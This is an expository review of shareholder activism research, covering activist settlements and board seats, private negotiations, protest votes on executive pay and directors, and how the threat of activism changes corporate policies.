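Research on lawsuits suggests why boards settle with activists. A defendant has little reason to pay a plaintiff who would probably lose in court, but if the plaintiff has a good case, both sides can save the cost of a trial by settling. Similarly, a board should be more willing to settle with an activist that could win seats in a vote, especially if the directors fear that a public fight would hurt their reputations.

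Bebchuk and colleagues found good support for the first part of this argument. They compared settlements with campaigns that ended in neither a settlement nor a vote. The odds of a settlement were 85% higher if the activist's stake was above the median, and 54% lower if the company had more than one class of shares. Funds with more past successes also obtained more settlements.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. A board was more likely to settle, rather than let the dispute go to a vote, if its chair was up for election (the odds were 2.9 times as high) or if many analysts followed the company. But it made no clear difference whether the chief executive was up for election, or how many other board seats the directors could lose.

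Boards also tend to settle late. Of the 211 settlements reached between the start of a campaign and the next annual meeting, 47% came in the last third of that period and 16% in the first third. By the last third, both sides have usually heard from the large shareholders and can better predict the vote, so those shareholders can influence a settlement without voting on it.

Winning a shareholder vote does not always protect a chief executive. DuPont spent $15 million to defeat the hedge fund Trian Partners in 2015, and its chief executive, Ellen Kullman, resigned five months later.

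### Why contracts name directors and not the chief executive

New directors joined the board in 84% of the settlements, but only 5.3% of the contracts, or about 21, provided for the chief executive's departure. A contract could easily require a chief executive to leave, but it could not enforceably require the board to choose a good successor, because no court could judge the choice. An activist that cares who comes next is therefore better off with allies on the board. The activist may also be wrong about the chief executive, and new directors can study the company's private information before deciding whether to replace them.

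Delay also saves the chief executive and the other directors some embarrassment. Sotheby's settlement with Third Point left the chief executive, William Ruprecht, in his job. Six months later the company announced that he was stepping down "by mutual agreement", and the lead independent director praised his "unwavering dedication". A researcher judging by the announcement's tone could easily mistake this for a retirement.

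Bebchuk and colleagues tested the idea that saving face matters by looking at older directors, who have less of a career to protect. With each additional director over 70, a contract was 8.3 percentage points more likely to provide for a director's departure. But the researchers acknowledge that activists may instead be keener to remove older directors. Contracts were also less likely to require a chief executive's exit or a sale of the company when cash flows were volatile, which makes a company harder for outsiders to judge. This fits the idea that activists sometimes want more information before seeking such changes.

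Chief executives often left soon after the settlement anyway. Their turnover averaged about 12% a year before the settlement, rose to 28% in the year after it and fell back to 14% by the third year. Turnover was 11% at similar companies that no activist had targeted. The link between departures and poor share returns also strengthened after settlements, but not significantly after contested votes.

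Some of these boards may have conceded only what they had already planned. If the similar companies are a good guide, 11 of every 28 departures would have happened without a settlement. The other 17 could still include some planned changes, because a board that is about to replace its chief executive gives up little by settling. Turnover was not unusually high before the settlements, but boards may have had plans they had not yet carried out. Keusch found that more chief executives left where boards had fought the activist, which is better evidence of pressure.

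### Whether boards buy activists off

Large fund managers such as State Street have worried that activists might use settlements to benefit themselves. In the 1980s, some corporate raiders persuaded companies to buy back their shares at a premium, which critics called greenmail. The managers kept their jobs, and the raider profited at the other shareholders' expense. If a raider held 8 million shares trading at $10 and the company paid $12 each, the raider gained $16 million.

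Private buybacks of activists' shares seem to have become rare. Bebchuk and colleagues found them after only 19 of the 399 settlements they studied. In most of these cases the company paid no premium, and in the rest the researchers could not determine the price.

A board can also end a campaign with smaller concessions. Many settlements reimburse some or all of the activist's costs, and the standstill keeps the activist from campaigning for a while. The average settlement added 1.79 directors to a board of eight or nine, so the existing directors could still outvote the new ones.

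Chief executive turnover more than doubled after settlements, which suggests that they were not mostly a way to silence activists. Share prices also rose by 1.16% more than the market, on average, in the five days around a settlement, and the new directors later received slightly more votes than the existing ones. These are averages, so some boards may well have given an activist a seat or two and changed nothing else.

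### Three counts of board seats in 2026

Activists won 84 of 85 board seats at American companies by settlement in the first half of 2026, according to Sodali & Co's *New Diligent Market Intelligence report finds fewer proxy fights* (2026). Proxy contests fell to 12, a third fewer than a year earlier. Settlements took 36 days on average, up from 16.6, so boards may have been bargaining harder.

The one seat that activists won in a vote was almost certainly at the supermarket company Ingles Markets, where the investor Summer Road nominated one candidate. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) lists it as the only contest to reach a vote by June 1 at a company worth at least $250 million. Six others had settled, and the activist had withdrawn from three more without gaining anything.

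Other counts of seats are lower. Barclays (2026) puts the total at 71. *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint*, by three lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb (Alsheimer, Ho and Shim, 2026), puts it at 25, of which 24 came from settlements. The year-earlier figures for the first two counts come from Diligent (2025) and Jenkins (2025), in *Shareholder Activism*.

| Count | Which seats it includes | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
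|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | Seats won from January to June at American companies, with no stated minimum size | 112 | 85 |
| Barclays | Seats won from January to June at companies worth more than $500 million | 86 | 71 |
| Cleary Gottlieb | Seats won in campaigns that began between January 1 and June 1, at companies worth at least $300 million | 31 | 25 |

Barclays' size limit probably explains why its total is lower than Diligent's, since activists often target small companies. Jenkins describes the Barclays seats as American, but Rossman and colleagues list the bank's yearly count under the heading "Global Board Seats Won". If the 71 seats are worldwide, the gap between the two counts of American seats is even wider.

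The Cleary count is probably so low because it includes only campaigns that began in 2026. Activists start many campaigns in the last three months of the year, before most American companies begin accepting nominations for the board, and settle them the following spring. A fund that approached a $400 million company in November 2025 and won two seats in March 2026 would add two to Diligent's total and nothing to the others. Company size cannot explain the low count, because Cleary's minimum company size is below Barclays'.

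All three counts fell by 17–24%, so the decline is probably real. In Diligent's figures, the share of seats that came from settlements rose from 88% to 99%, but the number of those seats fell from about 99 to 84. The share rose only because activists won almost no seats in shareholder votes.

Activists can gain fewer board seats without losing influence, because an activist that gets a company to sell itself doesn't need a seat on its board. Alsheimer and colleagues found that 39 of 84 campaigns in early 2026 included demands for a merger, sale or similar deal, compared with 19 of 75 a year earlier.

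### Settlements without a public campaign

On May 7, 2025, Charles River Laboratories, which runs tests for drug developers, announced that it would replace four directors and review its strategy under an agreement with the hedge fund Elliott. Investors had not known Elliott was involved, according to FGS Global's *Quarterly quick take examining a surge in surprise settlements* (2025). A researcher who started from a list of public campaigns would have missed this case, even though the agreement was public.

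Activists reached about 44% of settlements in 2025 before announcing a campaign, compared with 17% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to Barclays figures in MoFo's *M&A Annual Review 2025*. Rossman and colleagues counted a record 52 settlements in the United States in 2025. If the 44% applies to these, activists reached about 23 of them this way. FGS Global, which advises companies on such disputes, thinks that well-known funds see less need for publicity than new funds trying to build a reputation, and that boards facing unsettled markets were less willing to fight.

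Activists can also influence a company without a contract. A board may respond to an activist by immediately buying back shares or replacing the chief executive. If neither side promises anything further, there is no agreement to disclose. Bebchuk and colleagues call this an informal settlement. Their data suggest that it happens fairly often, because chief executive turnover also rose after campaigns that led to neither a contract nor a vote.

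### What investors report

Surveys can reveal private conversations that leave no public record. In a survey published in 2016, Joseph McCahery, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks asked institutional investors what they had done about companies whose shares they held. Of the 143 respondents, 63% had talked directly with management in the previous five years, and 45% had talked privately with a board without managers present. Far fewer had criticized a company in public. Investors typically tried to change a company before selling its shares in protest.

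These percentages show how many investors ever intervene, not how often. A fund with 500 holdings that met one board in five years counts the same as a fund that met 50 boards every year. The stewardship reports that Heath and colleagues used give a better idea of frequency.

Investors who care about influencing companies are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and they have reason to exaggerate, since clients like to hear that a fund looks after their interests. Investors can also truthfully report a discussion with management even if the chief executive listened and then changed nothing.

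### Two investors who opened their files

Letters written during a negotiation are harder to embellish than recollections of it years later. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) uses letters between TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund for teachers and academics, and 45 companies it contacted between 1992 and 1996. The fund reached an agreement with more than 95% of the companies. In more than 70% of cases it did so before shareholders voted on its proposal, so a count of votes alone would miss most of this influence.

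The researchers then confirmed that at least 87% of the companies had acted on the agreements, which largely answers the worry about exaggeration. But the fund was asking for fairly small changes, such as more diverse boards, confidential voting and limits on issuing a type of share that can help to block a takeover. A manager can grant all of these without running the company differently or risking dismissal, and some companies may have been planning them anyway. The high success rate is therefore good evidence that a big shareholder can get small concessions in private, but much weaker evidence that it could have removed a chief executive.

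For *Returns to Shareholder Activism*, Becht, Franks and colleagues (2009) had access to the British fund manager Hermes's records of its dealings with companies in its UK Focus Fund. The fund bought shares in companies that Hermes thought it could improve. Hermes worked mostly in private, so researchers who relied on public information would have missed most of what it did. Bebchuk and colleagues note that replacing chief executives was an important part of its approach.

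The fund did substantially better than the market, and Becht and colleagues attribute most of the extra return to its interventions rather than to skill at picking cheap shares. The interventions were serious changes, so the study is better evidence of effective control than the TIAA-CREF letters. But it covers a single fund, and a fund with poor results might not have let researchers see its files. British shareholders could also remove directors more easily than many American shareholders could, which would have made a private request from Hermes harder to ignore.

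### What a count of votes leaves out

Contested votes are a small and unrepresentative sample of disputes. Suppose activists make demands on 100 boards. In 30 cases the activist would clearly win a vote, so the board settles. In 60 the activist would clearly lose, so the activist gives up. The other 10 are close and go to a vote, and the activist wins half of them.

Large shareholders then become more willing to support activists. The activist would now clearly win in 60 cases and clearly lose in 30, while 10 would still be close. Settlements double, but there are still 10 votes and five victories. The votes alone would show no change, although shareholders have become much more powerful.

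Governance Intelligence's *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (2026) reports figures from the advisory firm Anteris for American companies worth more than $250 million. Of the 98 campaigns that had concluded in early 2026, six went to a vote. The Harvard forum's list has only one contest, probably because Anteris includes other kinds of vote and covers two more weeks.

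Anteris thinks the voting rules introduced in 2022 have made it easier for an activist to win one seat but almost impossible to win a majority of the board. If so, directors and activists both have good reason to settle for a seat or two.

### Disclosure rules and private talks

Recent disclosure rules may have made private influence rarer and harder to observe. MoFo warns that the SEC staff's February 2025 guidance on Schedule 13G may push large fund managers into a "listen only" mode, particularly on governance, environmental and social matters. The guidance does not restrict talks between shareholders, so an activist can still ask the big funds, before approaching the board, whether they would support it.

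In 2024 the SEC shortened the deadline for filing a Schedule 13D from ten days after an investor passes 5% of a company's shares to five business days. This leaves an activist less time to negotiate before other investors learn of its stake. The change makes little difference at the largest companies, where activists often stay below 5% because even a 4.9% stake in a $20 billion company costs almost $1 billion.

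The staff loosened its position in September 2026, and fund managers may now resume some conversations with companies. Until then, they had a legal reason to say less, whatever they thought of the companies they owned. A drop in the meetings they reported for 2025 would therefore be poor evidence that they had become more satisfied with management or less able to remove it.

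## Protest votes on pay and directors

Shareholders who fail to persuade a board in private can still vote against the directors or the executives' pay. These votes usually don't bind an American board, but the published results let researchers compare how much support a board lost with what it did next.

### One result under three rules

If a sitting director stands unopposed and gets 45% of the votes, with the other 55% withheld or cast against, the outcome depends on the company's voting rule.

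| Rule | What happens to the director |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Wins, because nobody else has more votes, and stays |
| Plurality with a resignation policy | Wins but must offer to resign, and the board can refuse the offer |
| Majority | Loses, and usually has to offer to resign |

Rourke, Wenger and Wendt (2026), in *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board Without Majority Support*, call majority voting the only rule that forces a losing director out. They work for Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which sells voting recommendations to institutional investors. But Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2016), in *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, point out that even under majority voting the board may not have to accept a losing director's resignation. Delaware law lets a sitting director stay until a successor wins the seat, unless the director resigns or shareholders remove them.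 Majority voting therefore keeps out a new candidate who loses, but may not remove a sitting director who does.

About 49% of the American companies that Glass Lewis covers use plurality voting without a resignation policy, and another 8% use it with one. Plurality voting is rare among the largest companies. Only 22 companies in the S&P 500 use it, compared with 999 in the Russell 3000.

Pay votes are binding in some other countries. British shareholders have a binding vote on the company's pay policy at least every three years, and Swiss shareholders have one every year on the total pay of the board and top executives.

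Under Australia's two-strikes rule, if at least 25% of votes go against the pay report at two annual meetings in a row, shareholders vote at the second meeting on whether to hold a new board election. If a majority agrees, every director except the managing director must stand again within 90 days. An American board could legally ignore the same level of opposition.

### How boards respond to weak pay votes

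American boards often change executive pay in response to shareholder opposition, even when they win the vote. In *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013) studied 269 companies whose pay plans Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest proxy adviser, had opposed in 2011, the first year American companies had to hold say-on-pay votes. In their next annual filings, 55% of the companies reported changing executive pay in response to the vote. On average, 39% of votes had gone against the plan at the companies that made changes, compared with 20% at those that made none.

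Boards were much more likely to make changes when opposition to the pay plan exceeded 30%. Of the companies where 25–30% of votes went against the plan, 32% made changes, compared with 72% of those with 30–35% against. ISS had warned that it might oppose a company's pay plan and pay committee the following year if the board did not respond adequately to opposition above 30%. Many boards were probably reacting to ISS's threshold, because it is hard to see why 31% opposition would otherwise alarm directors so much more than 29%.

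The most common changes were tougher performance goals and fewer perks, such as personal use of the company aircraft. Where ISS then supported the revised plan, opposition fell from 39% to 7%. Share prices did not clearly react to the changes, even those that satisfied ISS. The changes are good evidence that protest votes can change a board's decisions on the details of pay, but investors do not seem to have thought those details mattered much.

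Advisers now call support of 50–70% the "red zone". According to *Director Elections* (2026), such a result often matters as much in practice as a failed vote, because shareholders expect the board to consult them and explain itself.

### What happens after directors lose support

Votes on directors vary little. Cai, Garner and Walkling (2009), in *Electing Directors*, examined 13,384 elections between 2003 and 2005 and found that even directors of badly performing companies normally got more than 90% of the vote. Support was much lower only for directors who missed more than a quarter of board meetings, who got 14% fewer votes, and for those whom ISS opposed, who got 19% fewer.

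Even small differences in shareholder support for directors predicted what boards did later. When members of the pay committee received fewer votes, the chief executive's unexplained pay tended to be lower afterwards, and when independent directors received fewer votes, the chief executive was more likely to leave. Cai and colleagues found that the votes had little effect on the directors' own seats or reputations.

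Aggarwal and colleagues used a larger sample and did find consequences for directors. They followed 59,568 elections between 2003 and 2010. In 2,041 of them, shareholders withheld at least 30% of the votes. Of the directors in those 2,041 elections, 3.11% left by the end of the company's financial year, compared with 1.93% of the others. That is about 63 departures, only about 24 more than there would have been at the lower rate.

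Directors who stayed often lost status. After shareholders protested against three directors of the drilling company Nabors Industries in 2014, two of them left the pay committee. Directors who lost support also tended to later hold fewer board seats at other companies. Aliuddin (2020) summarizes the published version of the study, which extends the data to 83,496 elections and reaches similar conclusions.

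Aggarwal and colleagues found that directors who received less support than others on the same board were more likely to leave. They compared directors within a board because a company in trouble might lose both votes and directors. At companies with staggered boards, where directors may not face another election for three years, the link could not be distinguished from zero.

The study's short follow-up period misses later departures. Seven directors of the jewelry retailer Zale stood for re-election in December 2009. The study counts the two who had left by the following July, when the financial year ended, but not the three others who had gone by February 2011.

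Shareholders who vote against a director may want the company to fix a problem rather than remove the director. In *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections*, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2018) found that directors at S&P 500 companies rarely left after a large protest vote, but that the companies often fixed the problem behind it. A list of directors who lost their seats would leave out these successes.

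Organized protests seem to have stronger effects. In a "just vote no" campaign, an investor publicly urges other shareholders to withhold their votes from one or more directors. *Do Boards Pay Attention when Institutional Investor Activists 'Just Vote No'?* (Woidtke 2008) describes a study by Woidtke, Diane Del Guercio and Laura Seery of 112 such campaigns between 1990 and 2003. Public pension funds ran most of them, typically against large, poorly performing companies.

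Boards forced out the chief executive within a year at 25% of the companies targeted by protest-vote campaigns, compared with 7.5% of companies with similar sales and performance. When the campaign was about performance or strategy, 31% of targets forced out the chief executive, and half of the rest made other strategic changes. About two-thirds of these boards therefore took some visible action, although the votes were not binding.

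This is strong evidence that boards respond to organized protest, but the 25% figure may overstate the campaigns' influence. As with hedge-fund campaigns, some of these boards may already have been losing confidence in the chief executive. A public campaign also gives reporters a reason to describe a departure as forced, so researchers may have missed more dismissals in the comparison group.

### Proposals that barely pass or fail

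Protest votes tend to occur at troubled companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of a vote from the effect of the trouble. Some researchers address this problem by comparing shareholder proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. A company where a proposal gets 50.1% should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, so any later difference between them probably comes from whether the proposal passed.

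Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2015), in *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance*, applied this method to 250 proposals to introduce say-on-pay votes between 2006 and 2010, before such votes became compulsory. On the day of the vote, shares gained 1.8–2.7% more at companies where the proposal barely passed than where it barely failed. Boards did not have to comply, but passing raised the chance of adoption by 40–50 percentage points. If adoption would raise a company's value by 5%, a 45-point increase in the chance of adoption should raise the share price by about 2.25%, in the middle of the observed range.

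Profitability improved in the following year, but the researchers found no consistent change in executives' pay or their chance of leaving. They suggest that the yearly vote serves as a vote of confidence, which makes chief executives try harder. The comparison measures the value of having a pay vote at companies where shareholders were almost evenly split, so it cannot show the effect of support in an existing vote falling from 95% to 80%.

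The method also works only if nobody can tip a close vote. Bach and Metzger (2016), in *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?*, found that for every 100 governance proposals that passed by up to one percentage point, about 175 failed by a similar margin. Managers can see a running count before the meeting, which the proposal's sponsor often cannot, and they can spend company money on finding more votes. Bach and Metzger estimate that 11% of the proposals that failed by less than ten points would have passed without this advantage.

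In the published version, *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), Bach and Metzger report similar patterns in say-on-pay votes and director elections, and they warn against routinely comparing companies where proposals narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. Managers may have fought harder at the companies where proposals narrowly failed, and such managers may also run their companies differently in other ways. Cuñat and colleagues found no measurable differences between the two groups, but a manager's determination is hard to measure. Bach and Metzger's results also suggest that a count of failed pay votes understates discontent, because managers can avert some narrow defeats.

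### Results in 2025 and 2026

Protest votes at Russell 3000 companies became slightly rarer in 2026, according to first-half figures in *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026).

| Result | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pay votes | 25 (1.1%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Pay votes with at least 90% support | 72% | 76% |
| Average support for directors | About 95% | About 95% |
| Directors with less than 70% support | 261 | 255 |
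| Directors with less than 50% support | 57 | 50 |

Average support for pay was a little lower than for directors. *Say-on-Pay* (2026) reports an average of 92.1% in the Russell 3000 by late April 2026, and its figures imply 90.6% for all of 2025. Early results tend to be better than later ones, so the true improvement may be smaller. The median was higher, at 96.2% for January to June in ISS-Corporate's *U.S. Proxy Season* (2026), because a few very unpopular plans pull down the average. Maister and Sparling (2026) report in *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* that all five failed votes in the S&P 500 involved an unusually large grant of shares or options.

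Few directors who lose a vote leave the board. Glass Lewis counted 72 directors who failed to win majority support in the first half of 2025, out of 22,635 candidates at all the American companies it covers. Seven resigned, boards refused the resignations of another six, and the remaining 59 stayed without any action by the board. Fifty of the 72 served at companies with plurality voting and no resignation policy.

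Glass Lewis counted 33 of these directors in the Russell 3000, one of whom resigned. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted 57, possibly because they treated abstentions differently or used a different list of companies.

By about mid-May 2026, 25 candidates had each received less than half the votes that season, according to *Director Elections*. Only 10 of them lost their elections, because the other 15 stood under rules that did not require a majority. It is not yet clear how many of the 10 have left their boards.

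### Who casts the votes

Percentages of support from different years are not always comparable, because the mix of voters changes. Until 2010, brokers could vote in unopposed elections for clients who had given no instructions, and they usually supported management. The high support that Cai and colleagues found therefore included votes cast without the owners' instructions.

*Shareholder Activism – 2026 Mid-Year Review* (Mantel and Reda, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil program that lets individual shareholders sign up to vote automatically as the board recommends at every future meeting. Such a program can raise support for a pay plan without anyone changing their mind. Suppose owners vote 80 million shares at a company, 54 million of them (67.5%) in favor of the pay plan. If the holders of another 10 million shares, who never used to vote, sign up for automatic voting, support rises to 64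 million out of 90 million (71%). Opposition falls from 32.5% to 29%, which is below ISS's 30% threshold.

Large institutions are also changing how they vote. JPMorgan has replaced outside proxy advisers with its own system, which uses AI to analyze companies' meeting documents, and Wells Fargo has adopted its own voting policy. Vanguard has joined a program that passes votes through to its funds' investors. As more investors make their own decisions, an objection from ISS should change fewer votes, and boards may find it harder to tell why shareholders are protesting. But ISS still has considerable influence. At widely held S&P 500 companies whose pay plans it opposed in 2026, support averaged only 56.9%, according to Maister and Sparling.

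Index funds now own much of the stock market, and boards seem to respond less to their protest votes than to those of active funds. Heath, Huang and Shu (2026), in *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal*, studied mutual funds' votes in unopposed director elections between 2007 and 2020. A director opposed by an actively managed fund was 2.6 percentage points less likely to be on the board three years later, compared with 1.1 points for a director opposed by an index fund. Active funds' larger stakes did not explain the gap, which appeared even between funds run by the same company.

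An active fund can sell its shares if the board ignores it, which may push down the price, but an index fund has to keep them. As this explanation predicts, Heath, Huang and Shu found that the gap was wider where managers' pay depended more on the share price and where the shares were easier to sell. Signs that a fund was well informed made no difference. If their findings are right, a 20% vote against the board puts less pressure on it when more of those votes come from index funds.

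The SEC has proposed exempting many more companies from say-on-pay votes, which could reduce the number of failed votes even if shareholders are no more satisfied.

### Why support is usually so high

Shareholders' contentment may explain part of the 95% support, but it can hardly explain all of it. *2026 Say-on-Pay Trends* (2026) attributes the year's strong pay votes partly to good markets, which give investors less reason to protest, yet Cai and colleagues found that directors of badly performing companies also got more than 90% support.

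Habit probably explains much of the rest. In Aggarwal and colleagues' data, shareholders withheld an average of 3.8% of votes when ISS had no objection to a director and 22% when it did. Many investors seem to support the board unless an adviser gives them a reason not to, although some may have noticed the same problems on their own.

Ertimur and colleagues tried to determine whether institutions in the 2011 pay votes were following ISS or had done their own research and agreed with it. When ISS opposed a plan, about 34% of institutions with smaller stakes voted against it, compared with 25% of those with large stakes. If the large holders did their own research and the smaller ones would have reached the same conclusions, at least about a tenth of the smaller ones were following ISS.

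Boards may also settle objections before the vote, as the TIAA-CREF pension fund's letters showed. Ertimur and colleagues found 154 companies where ISS initially opposed the pay plan in 2011. Eight of them changed their plans before the meeting. ISS withdrew its objections to all eight, and shareholders then voted much as they did at companies ISS had supported from the start. The high support at these eight companies resulted from pressure that the vote counts alone do not show. Another 40 companies publicly disputed ISS's reasoning without changing their plans, and ISS did not change its recommendation for any of them.

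## Firms under threat but never attacked

If fear of an attack disciplines managers, they should behave differently when an attack becomes more likely, even at companies that are never attacked. Researchers test this by finding companies whose risk of facing an activist has risen and checking whether their managers change what they do. The test is useful because a low intervention rate could reflect either managers' fear or owners' weakness. Ideally, researchers would raise the risk at randomly chosen companies, but activists choose their own targets, often for reasons that might have led the managers to change anyway.

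### What directors lose in a contest

Directors will respond to a threat only if they have something to lose. Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014) followed the directors involved in every American proxy contest from 1996 to 2010. After a contest, incumbents lost seats on the boards of other companies as well as on the target's.

Directors of a badly run company might have lost their seats on other boards even without a contest. Fos and Tsoutsoura therefore compared directors on the same staggered board, whose election schedule is fixed in advance. *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests* (Fos 2013) reports that directors up for election during a contest lost an average of 0.65 seats on other boards, against 0.44 for colleagues whose terms had not run out. The published article puts the gap at 58%. This is strong evidence that the contest itself did harm, because the company's poor results should have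 hurt both groups. The comparison may understate the harm, since the colleagues also sat on a board under public attack.

Directors whom shareholders voted out lost an average of 0.81 seats on other boards. Those who stood for election and won lost 0.36, fewer than colleagues who never faced the vote. The extra penalty therefore seems to come from losing the vote, which gives a board good reason to settle or fix the problem beforehand. But shareholders may vote out the weakest directors, whom other companies would have dropped anyway.

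The directors' total loss is less certain. In the 2013 version, more than 80% of incumbents had left the target's board within four years. A later version, quoted in Deal Lawyers' *Study* (2014), puts the figure at 39% after three years. Both figures can be right only if about two-thirds of the remaining directors left in the fourth year, so the researchers probably revised their estimate. In both versions, incumbents' seats at other companies fell by about 6% a year. The 2013 version puts the median director's lost income at $1.9 million over the 12 years to retirement.

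Von Meyerinck and colleagues found that directors are also penalized for dismissing a chief executive. A threatened board may therefore prefer to change the company's finances and keep the executive.

### New money as a measure of threat

In *Governance under the Gun*, Gantchev, Gredil and Jotikasthira (2018) examined how American companies responded when activists threatened their industry. They combined records of hedge-fund campaigns between 1997 and 2011 with data on 45,357 company-years. Because activists may pick industries that are already changing, the researchers measured the threat by estimating how much new money activist funds had available for each industry, rather than by counting campaigns. They assumed that a fund with a large inflow has to invest it quickly and will mostly choose industries it already knows.

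Suppose investors add $200 million to a fund that has 90% of its portfolio in activist stakes and 10% in software companies. The method counts 90% of 10% of the inflow, or $18 million, as activist money headed for software, whatever the fund buys. Gantchev and colleagues added up these amounts for each industry, divided the total by the industry's market value and ranked the results. When an industry moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the share of its companies that activists targeted in a year rose by two percentage points, a large increase given that the average was 2%.

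New money might still arrive when an industry is changing for other reasons, so the researchers also compared companies within each industry. They expected directors to take the threat more seriously if they knew someone who had been through a campaign. They treated two directors as connected if both earned the same degree from the same school within a year of each other. For each company, they counted its directors' connections to companies in other industries that activists had targeted in the previous two years. Companies with more of these connections than the industry median formed the "high threat perception" group.

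Gantchev and colleagues then made a difference-in-differences comparison, like those in the studies of antitakeover laws. They estimated how the gap between well-connected companies and the others changed when the threat to their industry rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Each estimate covers about two years:

| Measure | Extra change at well-connected companies |
|---|---|
| Debt, as a share of debt plus equity | +0.8 points |
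| Dividends and share buybacks, as a share of market value | +0.4 points |
| Capital and research spending, as a share of assets | –0.4 points |
| Cash, as a share of assets | –0.6 points |
| Operating cash flow, as a share of assets | +0.6 points |
| Sales, as a share of assets | +0.8 points |
| Operating cash flow, as a share of sales | No clear change |
| Chief executive's pay | No clear change |

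The changes in financial policy were 35–80% as large as those at companies that activists targeted. Companies also tended to change whatever an activist could have criticized. Debt rose by 1.2 points at companies with less debt than the industry median and by 0.3 points at the rest, a rise that could be due to chance.

Over three years, the shares of well-connected companies gained about 2.4% more than those of other companies, while actual targets gained 8.5%. Suppose the threat rises by the same amount in an industry of 100 companies of equal value. Activists target two more companies, whose gains total 17% of one company's value. About 48 of the companies they don't target are well connected, and their gains total about 115% of one company's value. On these figures, someone who counted only campaigns would miss most of what activists achieved.

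That result is also a reason for suspicion, because the managers seem to have changed a lot to avoid a small risk. Even in the most threatened quarter of industries, activists targeted only about 4% of companies a year. Gantchev and colleagues reply that executives and directors may give up some freedom with the company's cash to protect their pay and reputations.

### Whether changing course kept activists away

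The same rise in threat increased a company's own chance of becoming a target within three years by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 6%. Companies reduced this added risk by changing their policies more than their competitors did. Gantchev and colleagues averaged the changes across all eight measures in the table and found that an improvement of one standard deviation removed a little under half of the added risk. Removing all of it took an improvement of more than two standard deviations, which few companies make. Where there was no threat, the same changes made no clear difference to a company's chance of becoming a target.

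This fits the idea that managers can avoid an activist campaign by making the changes an activist would have demanded. But Gantchev and colleagues warn that a company's policies, its share price and its chance of becoming a target all affect one another. Managers may improve a company for reasons unrelated to activists, which raises the share price and leaves less for an activist to gain.

### Shared shocks and school friends

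Gantchev and colleagues found no sign that companies with well-connected directors also moved first when many others in the industry were changing the same policy. They should have done so if these directors were simply responding faster to news of an industry shock, which could produce similar results without any fear of activists. The results also disappeared when the researchers replaced connections to targets with the overall size of directors' networks, or with links between people who had attended the same school more than two years apart and so probably never met. The school result makes it unlikely that the real cause was a shared background or a good education.

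In the most useful check, which covers companies that operate in several industries, divisions outside the main industry also cut investment and became more profitable. We would expect this if managers were preparing the whole company for an activist, but not if a shock to the main industry were responsible. The data on divisions are patchy, so this check supports the main result but could not establish it alone.

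Directors' connections to people whose companies had been through a campaign made more difference when activist money was headed for the directors' own industry. Fear, or at least urgency, explains that pattern better than learning does. Directors may also get good advice from these friends about which changes pleased investors, but such advice should be useful at any time.

### What managers change, and what they leave alone

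Managers under threat have reason to improve the figures that an activist will look up. According to Gantchev and colleagues, the data-storage company EMC started paying a dividend partly to distract activists from its large cash holdings. IBM hired two banks to draw up a defense plan. In a survey by an association of company directors, two-thirds of respondents reported preparing for a possible activist.

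Some of the measured improvements may be partly arithmetic. If a company with $100 million in both assets and sales pays out $0.6 million in cash, its ratio of sales to assets rises from 100% to 100.6% with no increase in sales. Cutting research spending also raises operating cash flow immediately, whether or not the projects were worthwhile. Cash flow as a share of sales did not clearly rise overall, which adds to this doubt, although it did improve in the divisions outside the main industry.

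Gantchev and colleagues count more debt and less investment as improvements because managers often hoard cash or spend it on expansion that owners do not want. This reasoning will be wrong at some companies. Chief executives' pay, which matters more to them personally than debt or investment, fell at actual targets but did not clearly fall at the threatened companies.

The gain in share prices suggests that owners benefited, but it is measured only against less connected companies in the same industry. Aslan and Kumar (2016) found that when an activist targets a company, its competitors' shares fall by an average of 1.37% over 11 days, because the target becomes a stronger rival. Gantchev and colleagues calculate that this would mean losses of $617 billion for competitors, against gains of about $73 billion for targets, and find it hard to reconcile with other research. But they cannot rule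 it out by comparing companies within an industry. If stronger rivals cost every company in an industry 3% of its value and the well-connected ones won back 2.4 percentage points, the owners of both groups would still be poorer.

Managers can also respond by making themselves harder to remove. In *The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests*, Fos (2017) compared the targets of every proxy contest from 1994 to 2012 with similar companies. Future targets were smaller, had less debt and lower valuations, and invested more. Their shares were easier to trade, and institutions and activists held more of them. Most of these traits also helped predict when a contest would occur.

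Before the contest, the targets' shares did badly. The companies cut investment and paid out more to shareholders, but they also built up cash, and their managers became more entrenched. Fos regards these changes as consistent with attempts to affect the chance of a contest. Cutting investment and raising payouts look like concessions to shareholders, but greater entrenchment makes managers harder to replace, so payouts alone give an incomplete picture of how managers responded to the threat.

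All of these companies eventually faced a contest, so the group excludes any that avoided one by changing course. Share prices rose by an average of 6.5% around the announcement of a contest, so the concessions had evidently left a good deal to fix. Contests over strategy or a low share price brought the largest gains, while those over governance did not raise company value.

Chief executives also try to protect their own voting power when a proxy contest is looming. Stock options carry no votes until the holder uses them to buy shares. Jiang and Fos (2016), in *Out-of-the-Money CEOs*, found that under this threat the rate at which chief executives exercised options to sell the shares fell by 80%, while the rate at which they exercised options to keep the shares rose by 60%. These executives clearly took the threat seriously, but their response did not benefit shareholders.

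### Companies that the threat does not reach

An activist needs to buy a stake before other investors notice and the price rises, which is easier when the shares trade heavily. Gantchev and colleagues found that the threat of activism affected debt, profitability and share prices mainly at companies with heavily traded shares. Debt rose by 1.5 points at these companies and by less than 0.1 points at the others. The gain in share value was about 3.0% at the heavily traded companies and 0.9% at the others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

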